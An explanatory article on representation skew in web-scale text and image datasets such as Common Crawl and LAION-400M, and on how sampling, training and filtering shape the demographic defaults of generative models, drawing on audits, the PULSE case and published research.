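# Representation skew in web-scale text and image data and what generative models produce by default

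## How a web corpus becomes a default output

Generative models produce new text or images after training on existing ones. Developers usually train them on a web-scale corpus, which is a collection of billions of web pages or captioned images that software collects automatically. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2024) studies two early versions of Stable Diffusion, an openly released image generator. Both learned from images with English captions, drawn from a pool of 2.3 billion. English, the United States and some groups of people make up a far larger share of such collections than population figures would suggest. Representation skew is the difference between the share a group, language or place has in a dataset or output and its share in a stated reference population. It becomes visible when a request leaves a detail unspecified.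 If a user asks for "a person" without saying who, the model still produces a particular person, and that result is its default output.

The prompt "a person, photorealistic" doesn't specify gender, age or skin tone, but a photorealistic face has to show something for each, so the image generator fills them in. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestri (2026) ran this prompt 400 times on each of two commercial systems. OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 returned men in 63.7% of the pictures, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image returned women in 99%. No single picture was a mistake, since a man and a woman both fit the prompt, so the skew is visible only in the totals.

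The prompt "a person" is underspecified because it omits attributes that the output must show. Training captions tend to specify more. Among captions that mention an occupation, Seshadri and colleagues found explicit gender information in 59.5%, as in "Young male nurse wearing surgical antiviral mask". Text can leave more unspecified than images can. A story doesn't have to mention a character's skin tone, but it still needs a language, and usually a name, a pronoun and a setting.

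### Learning a distribution and drawing from it

Text and image generators share a basic idea, which Lai, Song and colleagues (2025) set out in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*. The training examples count as draws from an unknown probability distribution, p_data. Training adjusts a neural network until its own distribution, p_model, comes close to p_data, and generating something new means drawing a sample from p_model. A standard measure of the gap between the two is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

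D(p_data ‖ p_model) = average over training data of [log p_data(x) − log p_model(x)]

The gap between the model's distribution and the data's is zero only when the two match, and it becomes infinite if the model assigns zero probability to something that occurs in the data. In the ideal case, training therefore preserves proportions. If a third of the doctors in the data are women, the best-scoring model produces women a third of the time when it generates doctors.

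Most text models generate text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, drawing each token from probabilities that depend on all the tokens before it. The probability of a whole text is the product of these conditional probabilities, p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) and so on. A single draw of "he" or "she" may set a character's gender, and the later words then match it.

A diffusion model works on the whole image at once. During training, random noise is added to pictures in small steps until only noise remains, and the network learns to reverse those steps. To generate a picture, the model starts from new random noise and gradually removes it, guided by the prompt, forming broad shapes before details. Different starting noise produces a different picture, so 400 requests with the same prompt return varied faces.

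In *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested how closely diffusion models reproduce the proportions of their training data. They trained the models on CelebA, a set of more than 200,000 celebrity photographs with yes-or-no labels for 40 attributes. They used no text prompts and no guidance, a setting that pushes images to match a prompt more strongly. They then generated 10,000 faces and compared the share with each attribute to the share in the training data. For clear-cut attributes, such as "male", the average shift was 0.71 percentage points. For attributes that lie on a spectrum, such as "young" or "smiling", it was at least 3.25 points. The paper attributes much of this difference to the labelling, because many faces are near the line between young and not young, and a slight change in the images moves many of them across it. A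 diffusion model can evidently keep the proportions of its data, but commercial generators add text, guidance and further training, which this experiment deliberately left out.

### Seventy in a hundred

The quantity that matters here is p(attribute | prompt), the probability that an output shows a given attribute when the user enters a given prompt. In principle it is a sum over every possible output x that has the attribute:

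p(attribute | prompt) = Σ p(x | prompt), over all x that show the attribute

Researchers can't add up all possible pictures, so they estimate the sum by running the same prompt many times and counting the results. *DefaultShift* (Yin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) accordingly defines a model's defaults as the distributions, across repeated samples, of attributes the prompt leaves unspecified.

Suppose 100 training images match a prompt and 70 of them show men. A model that samples in proportion to this data has p(man | prompt) = 0.7, so a batch of 100 generated images will contain about 70 images of men, and 95% of such batches will contain roughly 61 to 79. A model trained on the same data that always returns the most likely output will show a man in all 100 images.

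Sampling settings can turn a 70/30 split between men and women into output with anywhere from 70 to 100 percent men. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (2026) notes that the usual settings for text models change how sharp the distribution over next tokens is or which tokens remain in it. Temperature (T) raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. With T = 0.5, the 70/30 split becomes 0.49 to 0.09, or about 84 men in 100 after rescaling. A top-p setting keeps only the most likely tokens that together reach a chosen total probability. If that total is 0.7, the output contains only men.

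Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to answer A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3. It answered A in all 200 calls. When asked in a single call to describe the distribution, it correctly gave 70 and 30. The temperature was 1, the ordinary value, so the repetition came from the model's own probabilities, which were concentrated on one answer. In some tests, restoring a 70/30 split would have required a temperature near 17, but the interface allowed at most 2. These tests used ratios stated in the prompt, and reproducing a ratio from training data is a different task. Still, the result rules out the assumption that each call to a chatbot is an independent draw from everything it has learned.

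The example also shows the difference between three things that discussions of "biased output" often confuse. A distribution is skewed when its shares differ from those of some reference. It is narrow when a few answers, whichever they are, have most of the probability. The most likely answer is the one with the largest share, and it is the same whether the split is 51/49 or 99/1.

An output can have little variety without being skewed. If 96 of 100 pictures of construction workers show men, they match the United States workforce, where women hold 4% of such jobs according to figures used in *Newer Is Not Fairer* (Gupta and Brown, 2026). Two outputs can also have equally little variety but favour opposite groups. A set of 70 men and 30 women has the same entropy, a common measure of variety, as a set of 30 men and 70 women (0.88 bits, where an even split scores 1). Yin and colleagues found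 a similar problem when they compared the colours of objects from slow image generators with those from faster replacements. In 67 of 1,152 comparisons, the entropy hardly changed although at least 30% of the probability had moved to other colours.

The gap between sampling in proportion to the data and always returning the most likely answer widens quickly as attributes are combined. If 70% of the matching images show men, 70% show light-skinned people and 70% show young adults, and these attributes are independent, about 34% of faithful samples would show a young, light-skinned man. A model that always returned the most likely combination would show one every time.

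### Skewed compared with what?

A share is skewed only relative to a reference distribution, the set of shares it is compared with. Suppose the 100 images in the example show engineers, 70 of them men and 30 women. Gupta and Brown put the female share of US engineers at 16%, so women are overrepresented by that measure. They are underrepresented relative to the world population, which is 49.7% female according to the United Nations figures used in *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (Wei, Gulati and colleagues, 2026).

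| Reference distribution | Women in the reference | The 30 women in 100 images are |
|---|---|---|
| US engineering workforce | 16% | 14 points too many |
| World population | 49.7% | about 20 points too few |
| Equal shares | 50% | 20 points too few |

The same pictures overstate or understate the number of women, depending on the baseline. World population and equal shares give nearly the same baseline for gender, but very different ones for race. If 60 of 100 faces look white, the output is close to the US population, which is 57.5% non-Hispanic white according to the 2024 census figures in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026). But 60% is more than double an equal share among four categories (25%), and over five times the world share of about 11% that Wei and colleagues use.

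No worldwide statistics on race exist, so Gupta and Brown estimated that 11% by assigning the population of most countries to a single racial group by region (sub-Saharan Africa as Black, for instance) and using national censuses to correct for racially mixed countries such as the United States and Canada. Workforce figures can also be hard to match to a prompt. US statistics list janitors, about 29% of them women, separately from maids and housekeepers, about 89% of them women, and the prompt "cleaner" could mean either. Gupta and Brown used 46% as the share of women among cleaners and advise caution with that figure.

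Zheng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Be Generated?*, show how much measured skew depends on the baseline. They asked six language models to create "a CEO in the United States", 30 times each, and between 77% and 100% of the characters were women. Women are 33.0% of actual US chief executives and 49.8% of US residents. In a larger set of prompts, they kept the outputs fixed and changed the baseline from population shares to equal shares. The measured gap, on a scale from 0 to 1, changed by 0.28 to 0.36 on average, depending on the model. They also distinguish a reference, which records what a population looks like, from a target, which someone has adopted as the standard for outputs. Labour statistics can provide a reference but cannot by themselves justify a target. *Who Defines Fairness?* (2026) describes a system that lets the user choose uniform, national or global shares.

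### How audits count, and what they can get wrong

To audit a model, researchers enter the same prompt many times, label each output, and compare the share of each label with a reference. They often summarize the gap as the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of shares. It ranges from 0 for identical shares to 1 for no overlap. For the engineers above, the distance is 0.14 from the US workforce and 0.20 from equal shares.

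Small samples make the comparison less precise. A measured share near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points with 100 images and about 5 with 400. Small samples also inflate distances, because chance differences never cancel out. In simulations by Yin and colleagues with 64 samples from each distribution, two identical distributions appeared to be about 0.2 apart on average before correction.

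Labelling is the less reliable step. Balestri used DeepFace, a program that estimates gender, race and age from a face, as did Gupta and Brown. Seshadri and colleagues used CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption fits an image, and compared the scores for "a photo of a woman" and "a photo of a man". They dropped every image with a predicted probability below 0.9, which removes blurred and hidden faces and presumably some androgynous ones. For skin tone, Balestri measured the colour of facial pixels after correcting for lighting and matched it to the ten-step Monk scale, but blush and warm make-up on the women's faces still pushed the readings towards darker tones.

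*Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) tested the face classifiers FairFace and DeepFace on faces generated from prompts that named a race and gender. FairFace's labels matched the prompt in 95.7% of cases for race and 99.7% for gender, compared with 87.7% and 92.7% for DeepFace. The test is probably lenient. A model explicitly asked for an Asian woman may generate an unusually typical face, and the test left out Latino and Middle Eastern faces because classifiers confuse them so often.

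Human raters also confuse some racial categories. In the study by Wei and colleagues, 19 raters identified white, Black and Asian faces with 89% to 97% accuracy but often mistook Latino, Indian and Middle Eastern faces for one another. In *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026) had two members of their team and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash label the same 300 images. On Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the two people scored 0.786 with each other and an average of 0.715 with Gemini. For the Hispanic category, a related measure fell to 0.463. No better reference labels exist, because a generated face belongs to no real person who could be asked. Audits therefore measure perceived gender and perceived race, nearly always with only two genders.

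Measuring the share of a rare group takes more accurate labels than showing that a large group is the majority. If a classifier mislabels 7% of men and 7% of women, a true share of 70% men is measured as 67%, which is still a clear majority. But if Black faces are 2% of the output, and the classifier misses 5% of them and labels 5% of all other faces as Black, the measured share is nearly 7%, more than three times the true share.

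Text audits look for names, pronouns and explicit descriptions. Often there are none, so Zheng and colleagues report both the proportion of outputs they could assign to a category and each category's share of those outputs. They also separate prompts that don't mention demographics from prompts that tell the model to state them without specifying which. The two kinds of prompt measure different things, since a model that never mentions religion by default will name one if the prompt requires it.

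### Three explanations

Researchers explain skewed defaults in three main ways, which can all be true at once. The first is that the web corpus is skewed and models reproduce its proportions, so if 70% of the people in the data are men, about 70% in the output are too. The second is that training and sampling add more skew, through guidance in image models and through preference tuning, which rewards outputs that judges like, so that 70% becomes 85% or 100%. The third is that a vague prompt has no neutral answer. People tend to name an attribute only when it is unexpected, so a bare word like "mechanic" already suggests a particular kind of person.

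## The view that models reproduce a skewed web

In June 2020, Twitter users gave a pixelated photograph of Barack Obama to PULSE, a program that turns small, blurry pictures of faces into large, sharp ones. It returned an image of a white man. Pixelated photographs of the actress Lucy Liu and the congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez also produced distinctly white faces, according to The Verge's *What a machine learning tool that turns Obama white can (and can’t)* (2020). Robert Osazuwa Ness, a research engineer quoted in Vice's *This Image of a White Barack Obama Is AI’s Racial Bias Problem*, ran the program himself and got the same result.

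Yann LeCun, then the head of AI research at Facebook, blamed the training data. "ML systems are biased when data is biased," he wrote. He added that if someone trains the same system on photographs from Senegal, "everyone will look African" (quoted in Clark, 2020, *Import AI 202*). This is the simplest explanation of skewed defaults. A model learns what its data contains and how often, so if most of the faces it produces are white, most of the faces it learned from probably were too. People who hold this view look first to the dataset for the cause, and expect a better dataset to fix most of the problem.

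### How PULSE chose a face

The largest enlargement that Menon, Damian and colleagues (2020) tested in *PULSE* turned a picture of a face from 16 by 16 pixels into one of 1,024 by 1,024, replacing each original pixel with 4,096 new ones. A great many different faces shrink to the same small picture. The artist Mario Klingemann guessed "probably millions", all of them equally correct. The small picture works much like an underspecified prompt, since the program has to fill in features that the input doesn't determine.

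Most earlier programs learned from pairs of small and large pictures, with a penalty for the average error per pixel. The safest answer under such a penalty is the average of all the faces that fit, which is why their results looked smooth and blurred. PULSE looks for a single sharp face instead. It gets its faces from StyleGAN, a generator that researchers at the chip company Nvidia had trained on portraits from the photo site Flickr. StyleGAN converts a list of 512 numbers, z, into a face, G(z). PULSE searches for a list that satisfies

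‖shrink(G(z)) − blurry input‖ ≤ ε

In other words, the invented face must match the blurry input, to within a small tolerance ε, once the program shrinks it back down.

PULSE starts with a random list of numbers. It generates the corresponding face, shrinks it, measures the mismatch and adjusts the numbers to reduce it. It repeats this 100 times, which takes about five seconds. StyleGAN normally starts from random numbers drawn from a bell curve, and nearly every list of 512 such numbers lies at about the same distance from zero, √512 or roughly 22.6. PULSE searches only at this distance, because lists from elsewhere tend to give unrealistic faces or pictures of something else. Its results are therefore close to what StyleGAN would generate by itself.

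StyleGAN by itself generates mostly white faces. Menon and colleagues quote an analysis by Salminen and colleagues, who counted 72.6% white, 13.8% Asian, 10.1% Black and 3.4% Indian faces among its outputs. Bayes' rule shows why that matters for a blurry input:

p(group | blurry photo) ∝ p(blurry photo | group) × p(group)

If the pixels fit white and Black faces equally well, the odds are 72.6 to 10.1, or about 7 to 1, in favour of a white face. If they fit Black faces twice as well, the odds still favour a white face by about 3.6 to 1. The pixels can also be ambiguous, since a dark patch can mean darker skin or just a shadow. PULSE doesn't calculate these odds, and its search may not return faces in exactly these proportions, but the arithmetic shows how a generator's tendency to produce white faces can outweigh the evidence in a particular photograph.

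### Was it the data?

In a statement on the code-sharing site GitHub, PULSE's creators called the bias "likely inherited from the dataset StyleGAN was trained on", but acknowledged there might be other causes. They then tested several possible causes for a revised version of their paper.

The team tried other distances from zero besides the fixed one, in case StyleGAN's faces of people of colour mostly lay elsewhere, and saw no effect. They also restarted the search from many new random points, in case it had missed suitable faces, and this made no difference either.

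A third possible cause was a flaw in the first public version of the code, which returned its closest attempt when a search failed instead of reporting the failure. If searches failed much more often for people of colour, some of the white faces online might have been failed searches. The team ran PULSE on photographs from FairFace, a dataset balanced by race, with 100 examples per group and five attempts at each. It found a matching face for 79.2% of Black people and 83.4% of white people. For the other five groups the rate was between 87.0% and 90.2%, higher than for white people, so failed searches can't be the main cause. A match means only that the new face shrinks to the right pixels, so the face might still belong to a different racial group from the person in the photograph.

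Klingemann disagreed with the data explanation. He ran his own search on StyleGAN from different random starting points and got more varied faces from the same picture of Obama. "StyleGAN is perfectly capable of producing diverse faces," he wrote, and blamed the PULSE algorithm. His result seems to contradict the Duke team's test with fresh starts, although Clark notes that Klingemann wasn't using exactly the same components. Menon and colleagues also point out that a looser search can find almost anything. Other researchers had found more diverse faces by letting StyleGAN's inner settings vary freely, but the same method could make it reproduce cats. A StyleGAN network that can draw a Black face under some settings may not do so often under its usual ones.

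The tests are fairly convincing evidence that the white faces from PULSE come from StyleGAN, but they don't show how much of the skew comes from the photographs StyleGAN was trained on. The 72.6% figure describes generated faces, and Menon and colleagues didn't report the racial make-up of the Flickr portraits. They acknowledge that StyleGAN may have made an existing skew worse, because it is a generative adversarial network, a type of model that can neglect rarer parts of its training data. If, say, 60% of the portraits showed white people, the data would explain most of the result and the model would have added the rest.

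LeCun's Senegal example also leaves open whether a model preserves the size of the skew in its data. Changing the dataset would surely change which group dominates the output, so the data determines the direction of the skew. But he predicted that everyone would look African, and a system that always returns the majority group would produce that result whether the majority was 60% or 99% of the data.

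Other researchers objected that LeCun had oversimplified. Timnit Gebru, who studies fairness in AI, replied that bias does not come only from data. In a reply quoted by The Gradient, LeCun said that he had never claimed it did, and that in this case "the bias clearly comes from the data". He still considered data the main source of bias in most modern systems, and the best place to fix it. Deborah Raji, a researcher on AI accountability, told The Verge that "people of color are not outliers". She asked why nobody had tested for the problem before release.

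Clark raised a more basic difficulty with the Senegal example: far fewer datasets show people from Senegal than people from elsewhere. A developer who wants balanced data usually looks for it on the web.

### What a web crawl contains

Most studies of text data start from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has collected web pages since 2008 and shares them for free. It publishes a new crawl about once a month, usually with more than two billion pages. A Mozilla Foundation study cited by Common Crawl found that at least 64% of 47 large language models from 2019 to 2023 were trained on filtered versions of Common Crawl's data. C4, a dataset Google built in 2019 for its T5 models, comes from a single crawl.

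Web address endings, such as .com or .de, roughly indicate where pages come from. Common Crawl publishes each ending's share and groups country endings by continent. The 2026 figures run up to the March crawl.

| Address ending | Share of pages, 2015 | Share of pages, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| .com and .net | 76.5% | 45.0% |
| .org | 10.3% | 5.5% |
| .edu, .gov and .mil | 5.0% | 1.3% |
| European countries | 4.7% | 29.7% |
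| Asian countries | 0.8% | 8.9% |
| South American countries | 0.5% | 3.0% |
| North American countries | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| Oceanian countries | 0.9% | 1.5% |
| African countries | 0.2% | 0.6% |

The crawl has become much more international. European country endings went from under 5% of pages to nearly 30% in eleven years, and Asian ones from under 1% to about 9%. In 2026 the most common country endings are Russia's (4.6%), Germany's (4.4%), Japan's (2.5%) and the United Kingdom's (2.0%). Africa has nearly a fifth of the world's people, but African endings still account for only 0.6% of pages.

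These figures don't show what share of pages comes from the United States. The 1.6% for North American countries leaves out most American companies' pages, because those companies rarely use the .us ending. Most of their pages are in the 45% under .com and .net, which also includes pages from companies all over the world and which Common Crawl says it can't assign to a region. The figures for the other continents are therefore best read as minimums, since a shop in Lagos or Jakarta with a .com address doesn't count towards Africa or Asia.

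Common Crawl runs a language detector that recognises 160 languages and can assign up to three to each page. The organisation acknowledges an "overrepresentation of English-language content", and in December 2024 it launched a project that asks speakers of other languages to suggest web addresses. Vaughan, an engineer there, counted 266 contributions from 67 people in 2025, which had added over 4,700 addresses to the list from which the crawler starts. Each address can lead to many linked pages, but the number added is still small for a crawl of two billion pages. Skrenta (2026), in *Q2 2026 Update*, describes the goal as a dataset "representative of the open web" in language, community and culture. This goal uses the web as the reference distribution, so a crawl could meet it fully and still be far from representative of the world's population.

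The choice of pages may raise the share of English. The crawler can't visit everything, so it gives priority to addresses with high harmonic centrality, a score that is high for sites which other sites can reach in few links. If English is especially common among these sites, the crawl will contain a higher share of English than the web as a whole. Traffic rankings, which measure something similar, suggest that it is. In the May 2026 figures from W3Techs' *Usage of English as content language broken down by ranking* (2026), English is the language of 47.8% of the million highest-ranked websites and 59.8% of the top thousand. However, the crawler also limits how many pages it requests from any one server, and Common Crawl notes that highly ranked sites tend to be underrepresented as a result.

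### Is half the web in English, or a fifth?

Measuring how far a crawl departs from the web requires knowing how much of the web is in English, and published estimates differ by a factor of more than two. W3Techs, a company that surveys web technology, publishes the figure that journalists and researchers repeat most. Its *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* put English at 49.5% of websites on 15 August 2026. OBDILCI, a civil society organisation that has worked on languages online since 1998, put English at 20.1% of all web pages, barely ahead of Chinese, in its April 2026 *WWW State of Multilingualism*.

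OBDILCI also has figures for the Tranco list of the million most visited sites, which it says is the list W3Techs uses. Comparing the three sets of figures shows where the disagreement comes from.

| Language | W3Techs, websites | OBDILCI, pages on the most visited sites | OBDILCI, pages on the whole web |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 49.5% | 21.8% | 20.1% |
| Spanish | 6.0% | 6.4% | 7.7% |
| German | 5.9% | 6.9% | 2.2% |
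| Japanese | 4.9% | 2.9% | 2.2% |
| Chinese | 1.3% | 2.8% | 19.0% |
| Arabic | 0.6% | 1.6% | 3.7% |

The estimate for Chinese depends almost entirely on which sites are in the sample. OBDILCI's figure drops from 19.0% to 2.8% when it considers only the most visited sites, because the rankings behind the Tranco list favour European languages. The choice of sites hardly changes the estimate for English (20.1% against 21.8%), so the large gap between the two organisations' English figures must come from how they count.

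OBDILCI's *W3Techs Multilingualism Bias* explains the problem with an imaginary web of five sites and 62 pages. The first site has 10 English pages, the second has 5 English and 5 French pages, and the third has 10 pages each in English, French and Spanish. The fourth has 2 French pages, and the fifth has 10 Spanish pages. English accounts for 25 of the 62 pages, or 40%. But if each site is counted under only one language, and that language is English whenever the site offers it, three of the five sites count as English, or 60%. French drops from 27% of pages to 20% of sites, although three sites have pages in French.

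OBDILCI proposes dividing the English figure by the average number of language versions per site. The five imaginary sites have eight versions in total, or 1.6 each, and 60% divided by 1.6 is 37.5%, close to the true 40%. OBDILCI checked 1,000 random sites from the Tranco list by hand and estimated that sites on the list have about two versions each, which lowers the 50% from W3Techs to about 25%. The correction is rough. In its 2026 figures, OBDILCI gives an average of three versions, which would lower 49.5% to 16.5%, well below the 21.8% it reports for the same sites.

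It's also not certain that W3Techs counts this way. Because W3Techs describes only part of its method, OBDILCI's *Main Project*, a comparison of all the available estimates, says "we suspect" it does. OBDILCI's *English@Web* adds other possible sources of error. For example, an otherwise Korean or Polish home page may have English buttons, and a broken site may show an error message in English. When OBDILCI examined a sample from the list, as many as 20% of the sites returned an error.

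The 20% estimate has a different weakness, which is that OBDILCI modeled it instead of counting pages. The model combines the number of speakers of each language in each country, the share of people online there, and many indicators of how much those people publish and read. OBDILCI assumes that the amount of content in a language roughly follows the number of its speakers online, as supply follows demand. It gives a margin of error of about 20%, which it estimated rather than calculated. It also argues that W3Techs must be wrong about Chinese, because a language with 17% of internet users can't plausibly have 1.3% of the content. That may be true, but OBDILCI's model isn't independent evidence for it, because the model relies on the same assumption.

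Counts that don't use the model provide better support. Netsweeper, a web-filtering company, reported 26.3% English in 2023 and said it had examined 12 billion pages, although it hasn't published its method. University researchers in Greece followed the internal links of 100,000 websites with European Union country domains and found 28.4%. Another company, Dataprovider, got 51% in 2023, but it assigned one main language to each of 99 million sites, as W3Techs appears to do. The estimates fall into two groups, depending on whether they count pages or websites. Between 20% and 30% of pages are probably in English, and about half of popular websites offer English, perhaps among other languages. These figures are compatible, but the share of pages is the one to compare with a training corpus, since models learn from pages.

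The difference matters for the view that models mirror the web. Suppose that 45% of the pages in a crawl are in English. If W3Techs' 50% held for the whole web, the crawl would roughly match the web, and the skew would lie in the web itself. If only 20% to 30% of web pages are in English, the share in the crawl is 1.5 to 2.25 times as large, and much of the skew comes from how the crawler selects pages. Developers can't do much about who writes on the web, but they can change a crawler's priorities or give some pages more weight in training.

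A rough calculation suggests that English does make up a larger share of the crawl than of the web, though it doesn't show how much larger. W3Techs (2026) reports that 67.5% of .com websites were in English in June 2026. Pages with .com addresses make up 41.9% of the crawl, so if two-thirds of them are in English, English .com pages make up 28% of the crawl, before counting any from .org, .uk or .au. This calculation applies a share of sites to pages, and it includes the counting problem that OBDILCI describes. Halving the .com figure to allow for that problem would leave 14%.

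The share of English in a corpus helps explain why a model writes better English than Bengali, but even a precise figure would explain only some of the defaults in generated text. A story requested in English draws mainly on what the model learned from English pages, so its names and places depend on who wrote those pages. A corpus that is 20% English could produce the same English story as one that is 80% English, if Americans wrote the same proportion of the English pages in both. The country shares therefore matter more here than the language shares, but they can't be determined from .com addresses.

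### Two hundred million people in LAION-400M

The image data is easier to examine directly. LAION-400M is an open collection of 400 million images with English captions, taken from Common Crawl. The captions are mostly "alt text", the short descriptions that web pages attach to pictures. Early versions of Stable Diffusion were trained on parts of its larger successor, LAION-5B. For years, researchers could only examine samples of these collections, or the captions alone. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025), Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues labelled the people in all of the LAION-400M images they could still download, about 376 million images.

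They first ran YOLO11, a detector that draws a box around each person in an image, which produced 277 million boxes. They discarded boxes with a side shorter than 30 pixels, because below that size automatic gender labels no longer agreed reliably with human ones. This left 199,931,986 boxes in 107.5 million images.

To label gender, they used three models that can read images (InternVL3, Phi-3.5-Vision and LLaVA-1.6) to sort a sample of 3 million boxes into "female", "male", "mixed" or "unclear". They picked 100,000 boxes to which all three models gave the same label, 25,000 for each label. For the rare "mixed" label, they also accepted some boxes where only two models agreed. They used these examples to train a smaller, faster classifier, which then labelled all 200 million boxes.

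Race was harder because some groups are so rare that a random sample would contain few of them. The team searched the captions for countries and other words connected with each of seven groups, then had the three models label a million images per group. They kept only the boxes where all three labels matched the group searched for. They then trained a second classifier on 25,000 of these images per group, plus 25,000 in which race was unclear.

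On test images, the gender classifier was right 97.2% of the time and the race classifier 87.4%. These scores probably overstate accuracy on the whole collection, because three models had already agreed on nearly all the test images, and such images tend to be easy. On two separate sets of photographs, the gender classifier scored 95% and 90%. Girrbach and colleagues suspect that labeling errors in the second set partly explain the lower score.

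About 42% of the boxes show men and 35% show women. Excluding the mixed and unclear boxes, the split is about 55% men and 45% women. About 28% of the boxes are labelled white, four times the share labelled Black, the next largest group. But race is unclear in more than half of the boxes, so white people make up at least about 56% of those with a racial label. The true share may be higher, because the classifier labels white people "unclear" more often than people in any other group.

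Among people in the collection who have a racial label, the white share is close to the share in the United States and about five times the share worldwide.

Girrbach and colleagues apply the data view to CLIP, the caption-scoring model, writing that the surplus of men "explains why CLIP models treat men as the default gender". The surplus is in the right direction to explain this, but it is modest. A generator that reproduced it exactly would show a man in about 55 of 100 pictures of "a person". Of the two commercial generators in Balestri's test, one showed men in 64% of pictures and the other in 1%. Their training data is unknown and may differ greatly from LAION-400M, but a model that shows women in 99 of 100 pictures is very unlikely to be reproducing the proportions of an ordinary web collection.

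Overall shares can hide much larger differences between topics, though. Most prompts are more specific than "a person", and the relevant data for a prompt such as "a mechanic" are the pictures captioned "mechanic". An image collection with equal numbers of men and women could still show men in nearly every picture of a mechanic and women in nearly every picture of a nurse. The data view is therefore stronger as a claim about particular topics than about totals. In the same study, a simple linear fit based on how often men and women appear with each word in the data explained 60–70% of the variation in two Stable Diffusion models' gender bias across topics.

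### Who appears beside which words

Captions about crime show how strong such associations can be. Girrbach and colleagues searched for captions with any of 63 words related to crime and looked at who was in the pictures. They compared each group's share there with its share in the collection as a whole:

change = (share among crime captions ÷ usual share) − 1

A value of +100% means that a group appears twice as often as expected. The value for men was +57%, so if they are about half of the people in the comparison, they make up nearly four-fifths of those in pictures with crime words. The value was +206% for people who look Middle Eastern, or about three times their usual share, and +51% for those who look Black. Latino, Southeast Asian and South Asian people were between 13% and 20% above their usual shares. White and East Asian people were both 22% below theirs.

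A word match can't show whether the person pictured is a suspect, a victim, a police officer or an actor in a crime film. That distinction may not matter much for a generator, because it learns which faces go with which words. Training on these pairs can lead it to connect "criminal" with Middle Eastern faces more strongly than the size of that group would suggest.

The tone of the captions follows a similar pattern. After leaving out neutral captions, the team found negative wording in 33% of captions for images of men and 21% for images of women. The highest share, 40%, was for people who look Middle Eastern. These scores come from a program that rates individual words as positive or negative, so a neutral report of a war counts as negative. But a trained classifier gave the same result for gender.

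Girrbach and colleagues also looked for topics that go with each combination of race and gender. They used pointwise mutual information, which compares how often two things occur together with how often they would by chance:

PMI(group, topic) = log [ p(group, topic) ÷ (p(group) × p(topic)) ]

A score of zero means no association. Weapons and the military scored high for Middle Eastern men, and markets and food scored high for Southeast Asian people. For white people, several of the top topics had little to do with any culture, such as ageing, pregnancy and flowers. Girrbach and colleagues take this as a sign that white people are the default in the collection. This evidence is less direct than the crime-word counts, because the topics came from descriptions that InternVL3 wrote for each person, not from the original captions, so some of the associations may come from InternVL3.

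### Countries in captions

The collection's captions refer to the United States less than one might expect. The team counted captions that contain a country's name or adjective, such as "France" or "French". Among images that also show a person, the United States comes first (603,457), just ahead of India (601,939), followed by France (469,266) and China (421,725). When images without people are included, China comes first and the United States third.

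India has more images with a person than Australia (601,939 compared with 263,397), but Australia has about twenty times as many per inhabitant, since it has fewer than 30 million people and India has more than 1.4 billion. African, South American and Southeast Asian countries are also underrepresented relative to their populations. Girrbach and colleagues conclude that the collection leans strongly towards industrialised and English-speaking countries, as one would expect when the captions are in English.

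The near tie between India and the United States may not reflect how many pictures come from each country, because a caption can name a country without the picture being from there. "French", for example, also appears in captions about French doors and French bulldogs. More importantly, people tend to leave out a place that their readers take for granted. A photograph of a wedding in Ohio may have the caption "bride and groom", while one taken in Jaipur is more likely to mention India. If so, the count underestimates the United States, perhaps by a lot, since many American pictures would have captions that name no country. A user who asks for "a bride and groom" would also get results closer to the pictures with that caption.

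### Open data as a stand-in

All these measurements concern open collections, because outsiders can examine only those. The leading developers don't publish the data behind their current text and image generators. Common Crawl's use as a source for language models is well documented up to 2023, but developers filter it before training, and two companies can turn the same crawl into quite different datasets. Even when researchers label a private collection, others often can't check the result. According to Girrbach and colleagues, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues labelled gender and profession for a billion image-caption pairs in WebLI, a Google dataset, but released neither the labels nor enough detail to reproduce them.

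OpenAI trained its original CLIP model on 400 million image-caption pairs that it never released. Other researchers later trained models of the same size on LAION-400M, an open collection with about as many pairs. Al Sahili and colleagues, whose work Girrbach and colleagues summarise, found more gender bias in the models trained on LAION-400M and more racial bias in OpenAI's. Because model size and the amount of data were roughly equal, the difference most likely comes from the contents of the two collections, which is good evidence for LeCun's side of the argument. Someone who used LAION-400M as a substitute for OpenAI's private data would have expected too much gender bias and too little racial bias in OpenAI's model.

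## The view that training and sampling favour the typical case

Two models trained on the same web pages can have different defaults. Developers decide which pages to discard, how to build the network, how to sample from it and which answers to reward, and each decision can increase or reduce an imbalance in the data. Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, argued for examining these decisions in *Moving Beyond “Algorithmic Bias is a Data Problem”* (2021). She described the idea that a model merely reflects the bias in its dataset as "a surprisingly sticky belief", and wrote that unless someone intervenes, a trained model "can and does amplify undesirable biases".

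Hooker accepted that the data is skewed but disputed that the skew passes through training unchanged. She also argued that changing a design choice may take much less work than rebalancing a dataset, because rebalancing requires developers to know in advance which attributes will cause trouble and to have labels for those attributes and any proxies for them. Girrbach and colleagues had to label 200 million boxes to cover gender and perceived race in a single collection.

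### What filters remove

Developers rarely train on a raw crawl. For C4, Google dropped every page that contained any word from a public list of obscene and sexual terms. This rule also removes harmless pages that use those words, such as sexual-health pages, and probably removes more of them on some subjects than on others. Other text filters score pages by how closely they resemble sources the developers trust, such as Wikipedia, which favours formal writing. For LAION-400M, the creators used CLIP to score how well each caption fitted its picture, and dropped low-scoring pairs. If CLIP recognises a local dish or costume poorly, this filter can drop a picture of it even if the caption is accurate.

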